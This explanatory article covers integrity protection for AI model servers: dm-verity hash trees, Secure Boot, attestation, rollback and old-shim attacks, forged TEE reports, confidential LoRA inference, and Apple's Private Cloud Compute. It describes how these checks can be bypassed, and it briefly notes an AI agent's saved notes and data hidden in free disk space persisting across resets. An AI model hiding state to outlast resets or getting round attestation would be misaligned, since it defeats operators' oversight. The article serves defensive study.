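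One example is Azure Container Linux, which Microsoft offers for servers that run containers (packaged applications that share the host's kernel). It keeps `/usr`, the folder with most of the system's programs, on a read-only volume and checks it with the Linux kernel's dm-verity. It also supports NVIDIA GPUs, so customers can run AI models on it. Red Hat's equivalent, sealed images, checks whole files and is still a technology preview in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.2.

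### A tree of hashes

A server has to read an entire 140-gigabyte file of weights to check it against a single hash. dm-verity instead divides a volume into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into blocks of the same size, hashes those blocks, and repeats the process until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the *root hash*.

A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 of them. For 140 gigabytes of weights, the tree looks like this:

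| Level | Number of blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | The weights |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the data blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The four levels of hashes contain 269,134 blocks, which take up

269,134 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights

The publisher computes the hash tree when building the image and stores it on the drive with the data. The tree needs no separate protection, but the kernel must get the root hash from a trusted source. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that nothing beyond the root hash authenticates the data.

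When the model server first reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the entry in level 1. It then checks that level 1 block against level 2, and so on up to the root hash, computing five hashes in all. The kernel keeps verified hash blocks in memory, so most later reads need only one hash.

### Changing one byte

Suppose an intruder changes one byte of the weights on the drive. The hash of the block containing that byte no longer matches the one stored in the tree, so the read fails and the model server gets an error instead of the altered weights. The intruder could replace the stored hash, but this changes the level 1 block, which then no longer matches level 2. To make the tree consistent, the intruder has to rewrite one block at each of the four levels, which produces a different root hash. The kernel still has the original root hash and rejects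 the new tree.

The other 34 million blocks remain readable, so nobody learns of the change until a program reads the altered block. Detecting the change doesn't restore the data, but a publisher can add error-correcting data that lets the kernel rebuild a small amount of damage and check the result against the same tree. To repair larger damage, the operator needs another copy of the image.

The protection also depends on how the operator configures dm-verity. The kernel can restart or halt the machine when it finds an altered block, but one setting makes it log the problem and return the altered data. Another setting checks each data block only the first time the kernel reads it from the drive. This saves processing time but misses changes an intruder makes to the drive while the machine is running.

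### Protecting the root hash with Secure Boot

An intruder who could replace the root hash could build a matching hash tree for any set of files. The kernel documentation therefore recommends using dm-verity after a verified boot, or after starting from a trusted device such as a CD. Cloud servers normally use Secure Boot for the verified boot.

Azure Container Linux combines the kernel, its small start-up file system and its command line (the settings it receives at start-up) in one signed file, a *unified kernel image*. *Towards better Code Integrity on Linux* (2024), a presentation by Microsoft's Azure Linux team at the SCALE conference, describes this file as also containing the root hash. Similarly, the signed command line in Red Hat's sealed images contains a hash of the entire root file system, according to *composefs backend*, the documentation for bootc, the tool that installs them.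 If someone alters a program and updates the hash to match, the signature on the kernel image becomes invalid.

Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates on the firmware's accepted list. Linux publishers release boot loaders too often to send every version to Microsoft, so Microsoft signs a small program, the *shim*, that contains the publisher's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim, the shim checks the main boot loader, and the boot loader checks the kernel.

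ArchWiki's *dm-verity* warns that without this chain, an intruder can replace the kernel image and its root hash together. The chain prevents the machine from starting an unsigned replacement. However, Secure Boot accepts any program with a valid, unrevoked signature, including programs from other companies and versions that are many years old.

### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot gives outsiders the evidence that Secure Boot can't, by recording a hash of each component, the *measurement*, in the machine's security chip, the TPM. The chip has several registers, each with its own running value. A register normally starts at zero, so after measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃ it contains

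H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃)

Only a restart returns the register to zero.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay explain in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* how an outside party can use these registers. They wrote for routers and similar equipment, but servers use the same chips. By convention, register 0 covers the firmware, register 4 the boot loader and register 7 the Secure Boot keys and lists. An operator can therefore replace the boot loader without changing the expected value for the firmware. One register may combine thousands of measurements, so the machine also keeps a log of them.

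In an attestation, a separate computer, the verifier, examines this record:

1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, the *nonce*.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine returns this signed report with the log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the chip's certificate, recomputes the register values from the log, and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

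The nonce prevents a compromised machine from sending a saved report from before the compromise. *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Bhandari, Voit and colleagues, 2024) defines standard commands for this exchange. The drawback of this exchange is that the machine must wait for a new nonce before producing a new report. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, would let a verifier subscribe once and receive fresh evidence whenever the machine reboots or installs an update.

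A correct attestation report still may not identify the model. If the measured kernel image contains a root hash for the volume that holds the weights, the measurement covers every block of the weights. But Azure Container Linux's root hash covers only `/usr`, and operators usually store weights elsewhere. A server set up this way could pass attestation and then load a different model. To prevent this, the operator could put the weights on a second dm-verity volume and include its root hash in the measured image.

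The customer also has to trust the TPM that signs the report. On Azure this is a virtual TPM supplied by the cloud provider. Confidential virtual machines reduce how much customers must trust the provider, but researchers have found attacks on the hardware these machines rely on.

### Programs altered after the check

Fedorkow and colleagues say attestation aims to show that a device's software was unmodified "when the device started". They leave continuous checks of running memory to other researchers. If an intruder takes over a correctly measured program after start-up, the boot measurements stay the same, and a fresh nonce proves only that the TPM signed them recently.

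dm-verity continues to work after start-up, but it checks data only when the kernel reads it from the drive. Linux then keeps a copy in memory, the *page cache*, and later reads use that copy without another check.

Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* describes a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file while the file on disk stayed the same. By altering a program that runs with administrator rights, the user could gain those rights. Openwall (2026) explains that each request could overwrite four bytes of any file the user could read, and that the change lasted until the kernel dropped that part of the file from memory. Examining the disk would not have revealed the change. dm-verity would not have detected it either, because the data had passed its check before the user altered it.

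Rebooting the whole machine removes any change to the weights in the page cache. If the operator restarts only the model server, the server could load altered weights from the cache while the file on the drive still matched its hash. dm-verity doesn't check the working copy of the weights in GPU memory.

### What the writable partition lets back in

Many programs need somewhere to save data. Microsoft's *Verity Image Recommendations* advises adding a writable partition that survives restarts and redirecting the necessary files to it.

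Microsoft's *Verity and sshd* shows how to run SSH, the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely, on a verified system. Each server proves its identity with secret host keys, normally kept in `/etc/ssh`. SSH needs to write to that folder, so it fails when the folder is read-only. Microsoft therefore moves the keys to `/var`, on a writable partition. On the example's five-gigabyte disk, the verified system gets two gigabytes and `/var` gets almost as much.

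The server keeps its keys across reboots because administrators' computers warn them if a familiar server presents a new one. But an intruder who copies the keys can impersonate the server until somebody replaces them, even if the server has since rebooted from an intact image. The intruder can also leave files on the partition. These are harmless if nothing uses them, but a scheduled task or a service that loads plug-ins from `/var` could run them after a restart.

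Red Hat states that its seal doesn't cover `/etc` or `/var`. On most Linux systems, `/etc` determines which services start and with what settings, so an intruder may be able to change how the machine behaves without altering any sealed program. On a model server, the writable area is also the obvious place to store adapters, saved compiled code and an agent's notes, and an intact operating system would load them all again after a reboot.

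One way to limit this is to control which programs may run. Azure Linux with OS Guard, an earlier preview from Microsoft, includes a policy that allows only programs on trusted, signed volumes to run. If enforced, the policy would block a program that an intruder had saved in `/var`, but in the preview Microsoft ran it in audit mode, which records violations without blocking them. Microsoft ends support for OS Guard on 10 December 2026 and directs customers to Azure Container Linux, where it had planned to add the policy in a later release.

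Scripts are harder to control than compiled programs. When a trusted interpreter such as Python runs a script, the kernel may detect only an approved program opening a text file. *Ultraviolet* (Morris, 2025) proposes combining signed volumes with newer controls on scripts. These measures would still not cover weights or an agent's notes, which the kernel treats as ordinary data.

### Updating with two alternating images

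A fix to any file in a verified image changes the root hash, so the publisher has to build and sign a new image. Microsoft releases one for Azure Container Linux every week. Trident, its installation tool for Azure Linux, can keep two images on a machine and alternate between them, as Microsoft's *A/B Update* describes.

While the server runs from image A, Trident writes the new version and its hash tree to B. It then sets the firmware to start from B on the next boot only and restarts the machine. If B starts correctly and passes any health checks the operator has set up, Trident makes it the default. If not, the machine can go back to A, which the update did not change.

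This avoids the live CD's problem of repeating known flaws at every start, and it keeps a reset point in case the update fails. But Microsoft's *Manual Rollback* can return only to the previous image, because each update overwrites the older of the two copies. With weekly updates, an operator who discovers a month-old fault will find it in both copies and will need an older image from somewhere else or a corrected new one.

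Rollback is also useful to intruders. Suppose this week's image fixes a flaw that gives ordinary users administrator rights. Last week's image still contains the flaw, but it matches its own root hash and has a valid signature. An intruder who can change the boot settings can boot the machine from the old image, and an operator might do so innocently after a failed update. dm-verity and ordinary signature checks don't detect whether a newer version exists.

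To block the old image, operators have to revoke it, either by adding it to the forbidden list or by raising the lowest version number the machine accepts. Until they do, an intruder can use it too. But revoking it also removes the operators' fallback, so if they do it before testing the new image, a bad update could leave them with no image that starts.

### Old boot programs with valid signatures

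BlackLotus, which security researchers analysed in 2023, relied on an old program of this kind. Microsoft had corrected the flaw in its Windows boot loader in January 2022 but had not put the faulty versions on the forbidden list. The malware brought its own copy of an old boot loader, and the firmware accepted its signature, so even a fully updated Windows 11 machine was vulnerable.

HybridPetya used the same approach with a different program. The security company ESET found this ransomware in 2025 among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site. One version replaced the Windows boot loader with a genuine recovery program signed by Microsoft, which loaded code from a specially prepared file without checking it. The ransomware then encrypted the disk's index of files while showing a fake disk-check message. ESET saw no sign of attacks and thought the ransomware might be only a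 demonstration. Microsoft had revoked the signed program in January 2025, so machines with that update would not run it.

In July 2026, ESET reported 11 more old shims, all signed by Microsoft, that could bypass Secure Boot. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and other products, including exam software from Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. An attacker with administrator rights could copy one of these shims to any machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot software, even if the machine used none of these products.

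Each shim also trusted other old boot programs, in some cases nearly a hundred. ESET, whose researcher Martin Smolár discovered the shims, demonstrated the problem with a shim from Oracle Linux and a boot loader from version 7.1 of that system. The boot loader's publisher had failed to disable a command that loads unsigned code, so the attacker didn't have to corrupt memory or find a new flaw.

The 2011 certificate expired on 27 June 2026, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so it will accept a program signed under the certificate until somebody revokes the program or the certificate. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on 9 June, almost four months after ESET reported them.

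Revocation is also limited by storage space, since firmware typically has about 32 kilobytes for the forbidden list. The response to one earlier flaw, BootHole, took up about 10 kilobytes with three certificates and 150 hashes. Newer shims therefore also use minimum version numbers, so that one entry can block every older release of a component. But the shim enforces this rule, and shims older than version 15.3 don't support it. An attacker who installs one of these older shims can start a boot loader that a newer shim would reject.

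A mistake in the forbidden list can also stop legitimate machines from starting. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025), a notice about another pair of signed tools, tells vendors to test updates to the list thoroughly. It also advises cloud providers to confirm that their virtual machines enforce the new list, since a revocation has no effect on a machine that hasn't installed it. Nobody can revoke a program they don't know about, and ESET says that no one can reliably count the shims still in circulation from before 2017, when public records of approved shims begin.

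Attestation can help when revocation is late. A machine that starts through an old shim produces a different boot measurement, even if Secure Boot accepts the signature. A verifier that approves only current images can withhold users' requests and the key to encrypted weights from that machine. Operators can also remove an old image from the verifier's list without using the firmware's limited storage. However, the verifier can respond only after the old program has run, and by then malware may have reached the machine's files or firmware.

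Some owners can avoid other companies' old boot programs by replacing Microsoft's certificates with their own. They must then track every image they have signed, because a flawed one will still boot until they revoke it.

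## A language model server started from a read-only image

A verifier can refuse to send a decryption key to a machine with the wrong boot record. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) presents a model server that relies on this safeguard. Much like a live CD, the server starts from a read-only system that runs in memory. It cannot answer requests until two outside parties have each checked what it booted.

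The design is for a client with confidential text and a specialist company that has trained an adapter to process it. They want to run the adapter on the text with a public base model, using a rented cloud machine. The client doesn't want anyone else to read the text, the specialist doesn't want anyone to copy the adapter, and neither trusts the cloud operator.

### Starting inside a confidential virtual machine

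The operator of an ordinary virtual machine's host can read the machine's memory. In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts that memory and blocks the host's software from reading it. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hardware also records what the virtual machine loads at start-up and signs reports on it, so evidence of what was loaded doesn't have to come from a virtual TPM that the cloud provider supplies.

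In the system that Li and colleagues built, the firmware first checks the signature of the boot loader, GRUB. GRUB then loads the kernel and a start-up file system into memory, and a hash of each is recorded in the boot log. The start-up file system contains a compressed, read-only SquashFS image, which holds the service program, a manifest of approved files and OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, so the file system's hash covers all of them. The machine needs no hash tree because it loads the whole image before using any of it, whereas Knoppix keeps reading from its disc throughout a session.

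The researchers also blocked most ways of changing the system while it runs. It has no console, and its kernel will not load extra modules or switch to another kernel. Swap is off, so prompts in memory cannot be swapped to disk, as data could be with the Knoppix of 2000.

These restrictions matter because a boot record does not show what administrators do later. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, can open a command line with full rights inside a running confidential virtual machine. The system it presents releases keys only to an application that has passed a separate check, and it disables memory dumps.

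### Two parties check the same server

The adapter's owner opens an encrypted connection to the server and sends a random challenge of 32 bytes. The server requests a signed report from the hardware. The report has a 64-byte field for the server's own data, which it fills with

SHA-512(protocol version, challenge, connection key, session, role, workload, hash of the boot log)

The connection key is the server's public key for the encrypted connection. Including it in the report prevents the cloud operator from passing on a genuine report from an approved machine while the owner is connected to a different one. The role indicates whether the report is for the owner or the client.

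The owner accepts the report only if the signature is genuine, the hardware has Intel's current security updates, the boot log matches the approved one, and the 64-byte field contains the expected hash. The owner then sends the decryption key, and the server decrypts the adapter in memory. The client makes the same checks over its own connection before sending any text, because otherwise the owner could approve a server that secretly copied the text.

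The key exists only in the server's memory, so every restart erases it and the owner has to check the server again before the server can resume work. The report doesn't show when the machine last restarted, however. The challenge proves that the report is recent, but a server that has run for a month produces the same boot measurements as one that started a minute ago. A customer who wants proof of a daily reset needs further evidence, such as the restart counter that TPMs include in their signed reports.

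### Checking the weights in memory

The weights are too large for the image, so they stay on storage that the cloud operator controls. Checking the file's hash before telling the model software to open it doesn't guarantee that the software loads the same file, because the operator could substitute another between the two steps.

Li and colleagues' loader holds the file's contents in memory, hashes them there, and gives OpenVINO those same bytes without reopening the file. It treats the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the same way. The decrypted adapter never goes to disk. Using the hashed bytes would also defeat a change made to Linux's page cache after hashing, of the kind that Copy Fail allowed, provided the loader's copy is separate from the cache.

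The manifest is part of the measured image, so a party that approves the image also approves particular weights. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that not all deployments have this link. In a small demonstration, Sokolov changed the recorded model measurement and the verifier reported a mismatch. The demonstration used a software-emulated TPM and a placeholder value instead of a real model's hash.

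Even the correct adapter can have no effect if the server applies it wrongly. Each layer of the model computes

output = W·h + λ·B·(A·h)

where h is the layer's input, W the base weights, A and B the adapter's two small matrices, and λ a scaling factor. With λ set to 0, the server would hold the approved adapter but answer as the base model. The loader therefore checks λ, which should be 2 here, along with the names and sizes of the matrices. On two test prompts, the researchers confirmed that a λ of 2 changed the answers of the four- and eight-billion-weight models and that a λ of 0 gave the same answers as no adapter.

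### An update that locked the server out

Over 12 boots of the smallest model, the owner and client verified the server in 144 sessions, which shows that an approved server passes reliably. To test whether an altered one is stopped, the researchers also prepared four altered packages for each model, with the wrong identifier, hash, key or size. The receiving program rejected all four before the server became ready, though this test ran locally and not on the cloud machines.

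A more realistic test happened by accident. Before one run with the largest model, an automatic update changed three boot-menu entries on the cloud machine. Intel still listed the hardware as up to date, but the boot log no longer matched the approved one, so the verifier withheld the adapter's key.

GRUB has to read its menu before it can load the read-only image, so the menu was outside the image and the update could change it. A finalised disc would have prevented the change, but the verifier could only detect it. A routine update therefore stopped the service until somebody approved the new log or restored the old menu.

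Li and colleagues also compared the protected server's answers with those of an unprotected program in the same virtual machine. For each of the three models, all 400 test answers matched token for token. They always chose the most likely token and ran one request at a time, which avoids the variation that comes from processing requests in groups.

With the same eight-billion-weight model and software, an NVIDIA H20 GPU gave identical answers across three runs, but those answers matched the Intel processor's on only 396 of 400 prompts. An operator who tests a reset point on one kind of chip and restores it on another may therefore get some different answers even though the model is intact.

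The GPU was also about 37 times as fast, at 72 tokens per second compared with 2. The read-only service runs entirely on the CPU, which is fast enough for overnight document work but slow for conversation with a model of that size.

### The cost of a reset

Li and colleagues restarted each model three times on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Model size | From reboot to ready | From receiving the key to ready, on average |
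|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 92–129 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 4 billion weights | 147–200 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 8 billion weights | 158–182 seconds | 29 seconds |

Most of the delay comes before the key arrives. Very little of it comes from Secure Boot, which added about three seconds to a 90-second start in a separate test.

For the eight-billion-weight model, 170 seconds is the middle of the range. The share of time lost to resets is then

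- once a day: 170 ÷ 86,400 = 0.2%
- once an hour: 170 ÷ 3,600 = 4.7%
- every ten minutes: 170 ÷ 600 = 28%

A request to this model took 11 seconds on average, so a server that rebooted after every request would spend 94% of its time rebooting. An operator with several servers could restart them in turn so that users would not notice an hourly reset, but this would not reduce the total capacity lost.

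Agents can start much faster if they share a virtual machine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. In their tests, a new confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot, while a new agent in Omega took about a tenth of a second. They also timed the checks:

| What the check covers | Time |
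|---|---|
| The platform, including the processor and GPU | 8.3 seconds |
| The model | 15.6 seconds |
| The agent's program | 1.6 seconds |
| One request and its answer | about 0.2 seconds |

Omega reuses the measurements of parts that have not changed, so most requests need only the last of these checks. A reused measurement describes the model as it was when Omega hashed it. The test model had eight billion weights and took up about 8.5 gigabytes. If checking time grows in proportion to size, a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four minutes, longer than the entire restart of the server Li and colleagues tested.

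The Omega figures come from a prototype that lacks two protections included in the design, trusted boot and the hardware barrier between agents and the platform. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add less than 0.1% to the time a task takes, but give no estimate for trusted boot.

Restarting an agent in Omega also resets less than a reboot does. The platform and the model server keep running, and the agent's long-term memory stays in an encrypted log on disk. A counter lets Omega detect when somebody has replaced the log with an older copy. This check stops a dishonest cloud operator from making an agent forget something, but an honest operator who returned the memory to an earlier reset point would also trigger it.

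Schambach and colleagues measured a much shorter time, about 1.2 seconds, for checking an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU together. That is close to a best case, since the verifier ran on the same machine and already had the certificates it needed. They also had to skip one signature check because their processors were pre-production models.

On a GPU server, running in confidential mode may reduce performance more than regular resets do. The same researchers found that, for a model with eight billion weights, this mode lengthened the time between tokens by 35% to 74%, with the smallest increases when the GPU processed many requests together. Bodea and colleagues found a difference in throughput of less than 3%, but they tested at one request per second, a light load that may have hidden some of the slowdown.

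### What a restart clears from memory

Ending the model server's program removes less than rebooting the machine. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested software for running models on personal computers. They put a random marker in each prompt and searched the program's memory for it after the model had answered. They could still recover prompts because the program had made several copies while processing them. Code meant to overwrite the copies removed many of them but not all.

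When the program ends, this memory returns to the operating system, which may not clear it until another program needs it. Some of the applications also saved prompts to disk as plain text, and those copies would survive any restart.

Confidential virtual machines encrypt their data in main memory. The processor uses a new key each time the host creates one, so nobody can read what the previous machine left there. GPU memory must be handled separately.

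On many AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs, a flaw called LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast area of the GPU's memory. With a seven-billion-weight model on one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's response, an operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears its registers between one program and the next.

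NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have a stricter rule. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU set up encryption keys at the start of a session. Once those keys are gone, the GPU won't start a new session until a reset has scrubbed it, according to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025). Rebooting the virtual machine ends the session, so the GPU must be scrubbed before the machine can use it again.

Restarting only the model server may not trigger the scrub. Operators who follow the guide turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded and the session open when no program is using the GPU. An operator who wants the scrub therefore has to reboot the virtual machine or reset the GPU. The setting that puts the GPU into confidential mode survives both, because a chip on the card stores it.

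Outsiders can check little of this themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only the system's kernel module is open source. Where the researchers could not test a component, they offered informed guesses about how it worked. The GPU's signed report gives only partial evidence, because it covers selected settings and firmware but not the full contents of memory.

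### NVIDIA's design for model images

NVIDIA also publishes a reference design, last updated in June 2026, for companies that want to run someone else's private model on machines they control. According to its *Introduction*, AI companies usually protect their weights by keeping the model on their own servers, while many customers want to keep their data in-house. The design is meant to satisfy both by running the model in a confidential virtual machine on the customer's hardware.

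The model's provider builds the boot image. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image should contain only what the service needs:

- the model server and the GPU's software libraries
- the program that collects attestation evidence
- start-up scripts, certificate setup and health checks

Nobody can log in through SSH, and any emergency access needs separate approval. The weights can be in the image or on other storage, but they stay encrypted until the virtual machine passes its checks. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out those checks, which cover the processor, the GPU and the boot image. The verifier rejects old reports, unexpected firmware and disabled security features. A key service sends the key for the weights only after the verifier approves the virtual machine.

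Under NVIDIA's design, temporary readable files should stay in the virtual machine's protected storage and must be deleted at shutdown. A crash or power cut could interrupt the deletion. A system that keeps such files only in memory, as Li and colleagues do with the decrypted adapter, doesn't depend on an orderly shutdown. NVIDIA's design also allows readable weights on encrypted storage inside the virtual machine if the provider's policy permits it, so an operator has to find out whether that storage survives a restart.

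NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read the weights, prompts or key-value cache to be inside the attested boundary. An ordinary shared cache server that held readable conversations would be outside that boundary, even if every model server had started correctly.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the provider to record and approve new measurements after any change to the guest image, before the new image can receive keys. This would turn an unplanned update like the one described above into a scheduled step. The provider also keeps the measurements needed for rollback. As with signed server images, an intruder could exploit an old version that remains approved.

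In an emergency, the provider can stop releasing keys. A machine that already has the key could keep running until its next restart unless somebody shuts it down, so frequent resets would also limit how long a withdrawn model can stay in service.

### Forged reports

These checks rely on the assumption that only a protected machine can produce a valid report. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge such a report. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they observed traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and extracted a key used to certify attestation reports. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which Li and colleagues require. With the key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked.

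They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running AI software without any protection, by presenting a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted other signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the work came weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't protect against physical attacks of this kind. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel did not assign the problem a vulnerability number, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors through a microcode update, which changes the processor's built-in instructions.

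The attack weakens an outsider's evidence that the read-only image loaded correctly, though it doesn't stop the image from doing so. How much it weakens that evidence depends on who might be faking it. Neither an AI agent inside the server nor an intruder on the network can attach a device to the memory. But a key extracted from one machine can sign false reports for another, so an intruder could use a key that somebody else had obtained. A verifier that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor would accept those reports.

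The cloud operator is a more serious problem, because Li and colleagues designed their system for clients who don't trust the operator, and the operator has physical access to the server. A dishonest operator could forge a report to obtain both the adapter's key and the client's text. NVIDIA's design has the same weakness, but there the possible attacker is the customer, who must not see the weights but may have the machine on its own premises. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks that their system should withstand, but their system relies on the Intel technology that TEE.fail broke.

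Other attacks need only control of the host's software. Li and colleagues cite TDXdown and TDXploit, in which the host runs a confidential virtual machine one step at a time and infers what it is doing. They acknowledge that attestation identifies the software but does not limit such leaks, and that timing and the number of network packets may also reveal information about a prompt. These leaks threaten confidentiality more than they threaten the reset, because learning a prompt does not change what the server loads next time, although a leaked signing key would be more damaging.

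Chuang and colleagues expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest that verifiers check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from individual processors known to be in one. Either measure would make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere, but the client would again have to trust the people who run the data centre.

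## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the flaw in its writable storage

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, runs small models on the device and sends harder tasks to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple announced in 2024. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that a Mac could proofread a text by itself but sent it to Apple's servers for a summary. The software makes this choice without telling the user.

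A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple can't use the end-to-end encryption that protects its messaging service. Apple instead promises that each server, or *node*, keeps nothing once it has answered. The reset is mainly meant to protect users' privacy, but it also removes things an intruder might leave behind.

### What a node can run

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the nodes use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system made from parts of iOS and macOS. Secure Boot checks the system as it starts. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, then loads a list of all the code that may run on the node. Apple signs the list, and nobody can add to it while the node runs.

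A node also can't generate new machine code as it runs, which avoids the problem that Babcock and colleagues foresaw for lists of approved code.

Apple protects the weights in the same way as the system's programs. It uses the Signed System Volume, a method from the Mac that checks data against a signed tree of hashes, much as dm-verity does. Azure Container Linux instead leaves operators to protect the weights.

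Apple's staff can't log in to a node remotely, even during an outage, because the node has no remote shell. It has no debugging tools or general-purpose logging either. Only records in formats that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance may leave it.

### Erasing a disk by discarding its key

Programs on a node still need somewhere to write, so each node has an encrypted, writable data volume. The Secure Enclave generates a new random key for this volume every time the node reboots and never saves the key. This method, called *cryptographic erasure*, may leave the old data on the drive, but nobody can decrypt it.

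It takes almost no time, however large the drive is. Overwriting one terabyte at two gigabytes per second would take

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

Cryptographic erasure also covers free disk space, where Babcock and colleagues worried that an AI could hide information. After a key change, anything hidden there would look like random bytes in the next run.

The method fails if a copy of the key survives or if someone can predict the random numbers used to generate it. Apple ties the erasure to a reboot of the Secure Enclave, so restarting only the node's ordinary programs leaves the key and the data in place.

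Between reboots, Apple relies on software to clear user data. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data after completing the request, and the node periodically replaces the areas of memory that handle user data in case any remains there. A bug could prevent the deletion, but data written to the drive would still become unreadable at the next full reboot.

### How a device chooses a node

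A user's device decides whether to trust a node before sending it anything:

1. The device asks for available nodes, and Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, suggests a few.
2. The device checks each node's certificate. Apple issues these after inspecting the hardware, a process that an outside observer monitors.
3. The device reads the node's attestation, a signed report of its software, and looks for a matching release in a public log.
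4. The device encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it.

The log in step 3 is a *transparency log*, a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly edit. Such logs usually arrange the hashes of their entries in a tree like dm-verity's, and the operator signs the hash at the root. To prove that the log contains a release, the operator supplies the hashes that connect the release to the root, about 20 in a log of a million entries. Similar proofs show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If Apple removed an entry, anyone who had saved an earlier root could detect the removal.

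An operator might also show one log to a particular victim and another to everyone else. To catch this, people have to compare the roots they have received.

If the log is kept honestly, Apple can't run special software on one user's node without listing it publicly. But being listed doesn't prove that a release is safe. Apple also can't withdraw a release from the log after someone finds a flaw, so it has to retire old versions in another way, such as no longer approving them for its nodes.

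Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one node from obtaining a particular person's requests. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and carry a credential that doesn't identify the user. The load balancer therefore can't choose nodes based on who sent the request. Because each device encrypts its request for only a few nodes, a compromised node can read only a small share of the traffic.

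Some tasks now involve several nodes. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, captured a contents list from Apple's security guide. According to the list, nodes can check each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. The list also includes an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state" while a connection lasts, so the relevant reset for that agent comes when the connection ends, not after each answer.

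### Nodes in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some of this work in Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes with TDX-capable Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. These nodes handle the most demanding requests, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

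This changes the answer to an early objection from the security company Trail of Bits. The company wrote in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", which meant Apple was in effect vouching for itself. On Google Cloud, the attestation of any component that could leak user data must start from at least two *roots of trust* from independent vendors. A root of trust is hardware whose signature a verifier accepts without further proof.

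An attacker with a stolen Intel signing key, like the one Chuang and colleagues extracted, would therefore also have to defeat another company's hardware. But Apple still approves the software and writes the phone program that checks it, so the objection still partly applies.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system. Such a ledger makes it possible to accept reports only from known processors, as Chuang and colleagues suggested, but it protects less against someone who can physically tamper with a listed machine.

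Apple uses confidential virtual machines but also applies its rules on transparency and staff access to the host's firmware and operating system, because attacks such as TDXdown work from the host.

Many users share the same inference software, so an intruder who took it over could wait for other people's requests. Apple limits this risk by replacing the software after a short time, though the announcement doesn't specify how long. This partial reset avoids the delay of rebooting the virtual machine. The keys that nodes use to prove their identity stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input.

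Apple said it would phase in these protections during a preview over the summer, so early requests did not necessarily have all of them.

### A planted file that survived a restart

CVE-2026-20685 was a flaw that let an attacker put files on a node's data volume. Drinor Selmanaj, who discovered it, is the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). Apple disclosed the flaw on 18 May 2026, and Sentry published his account, *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), on 31 July.

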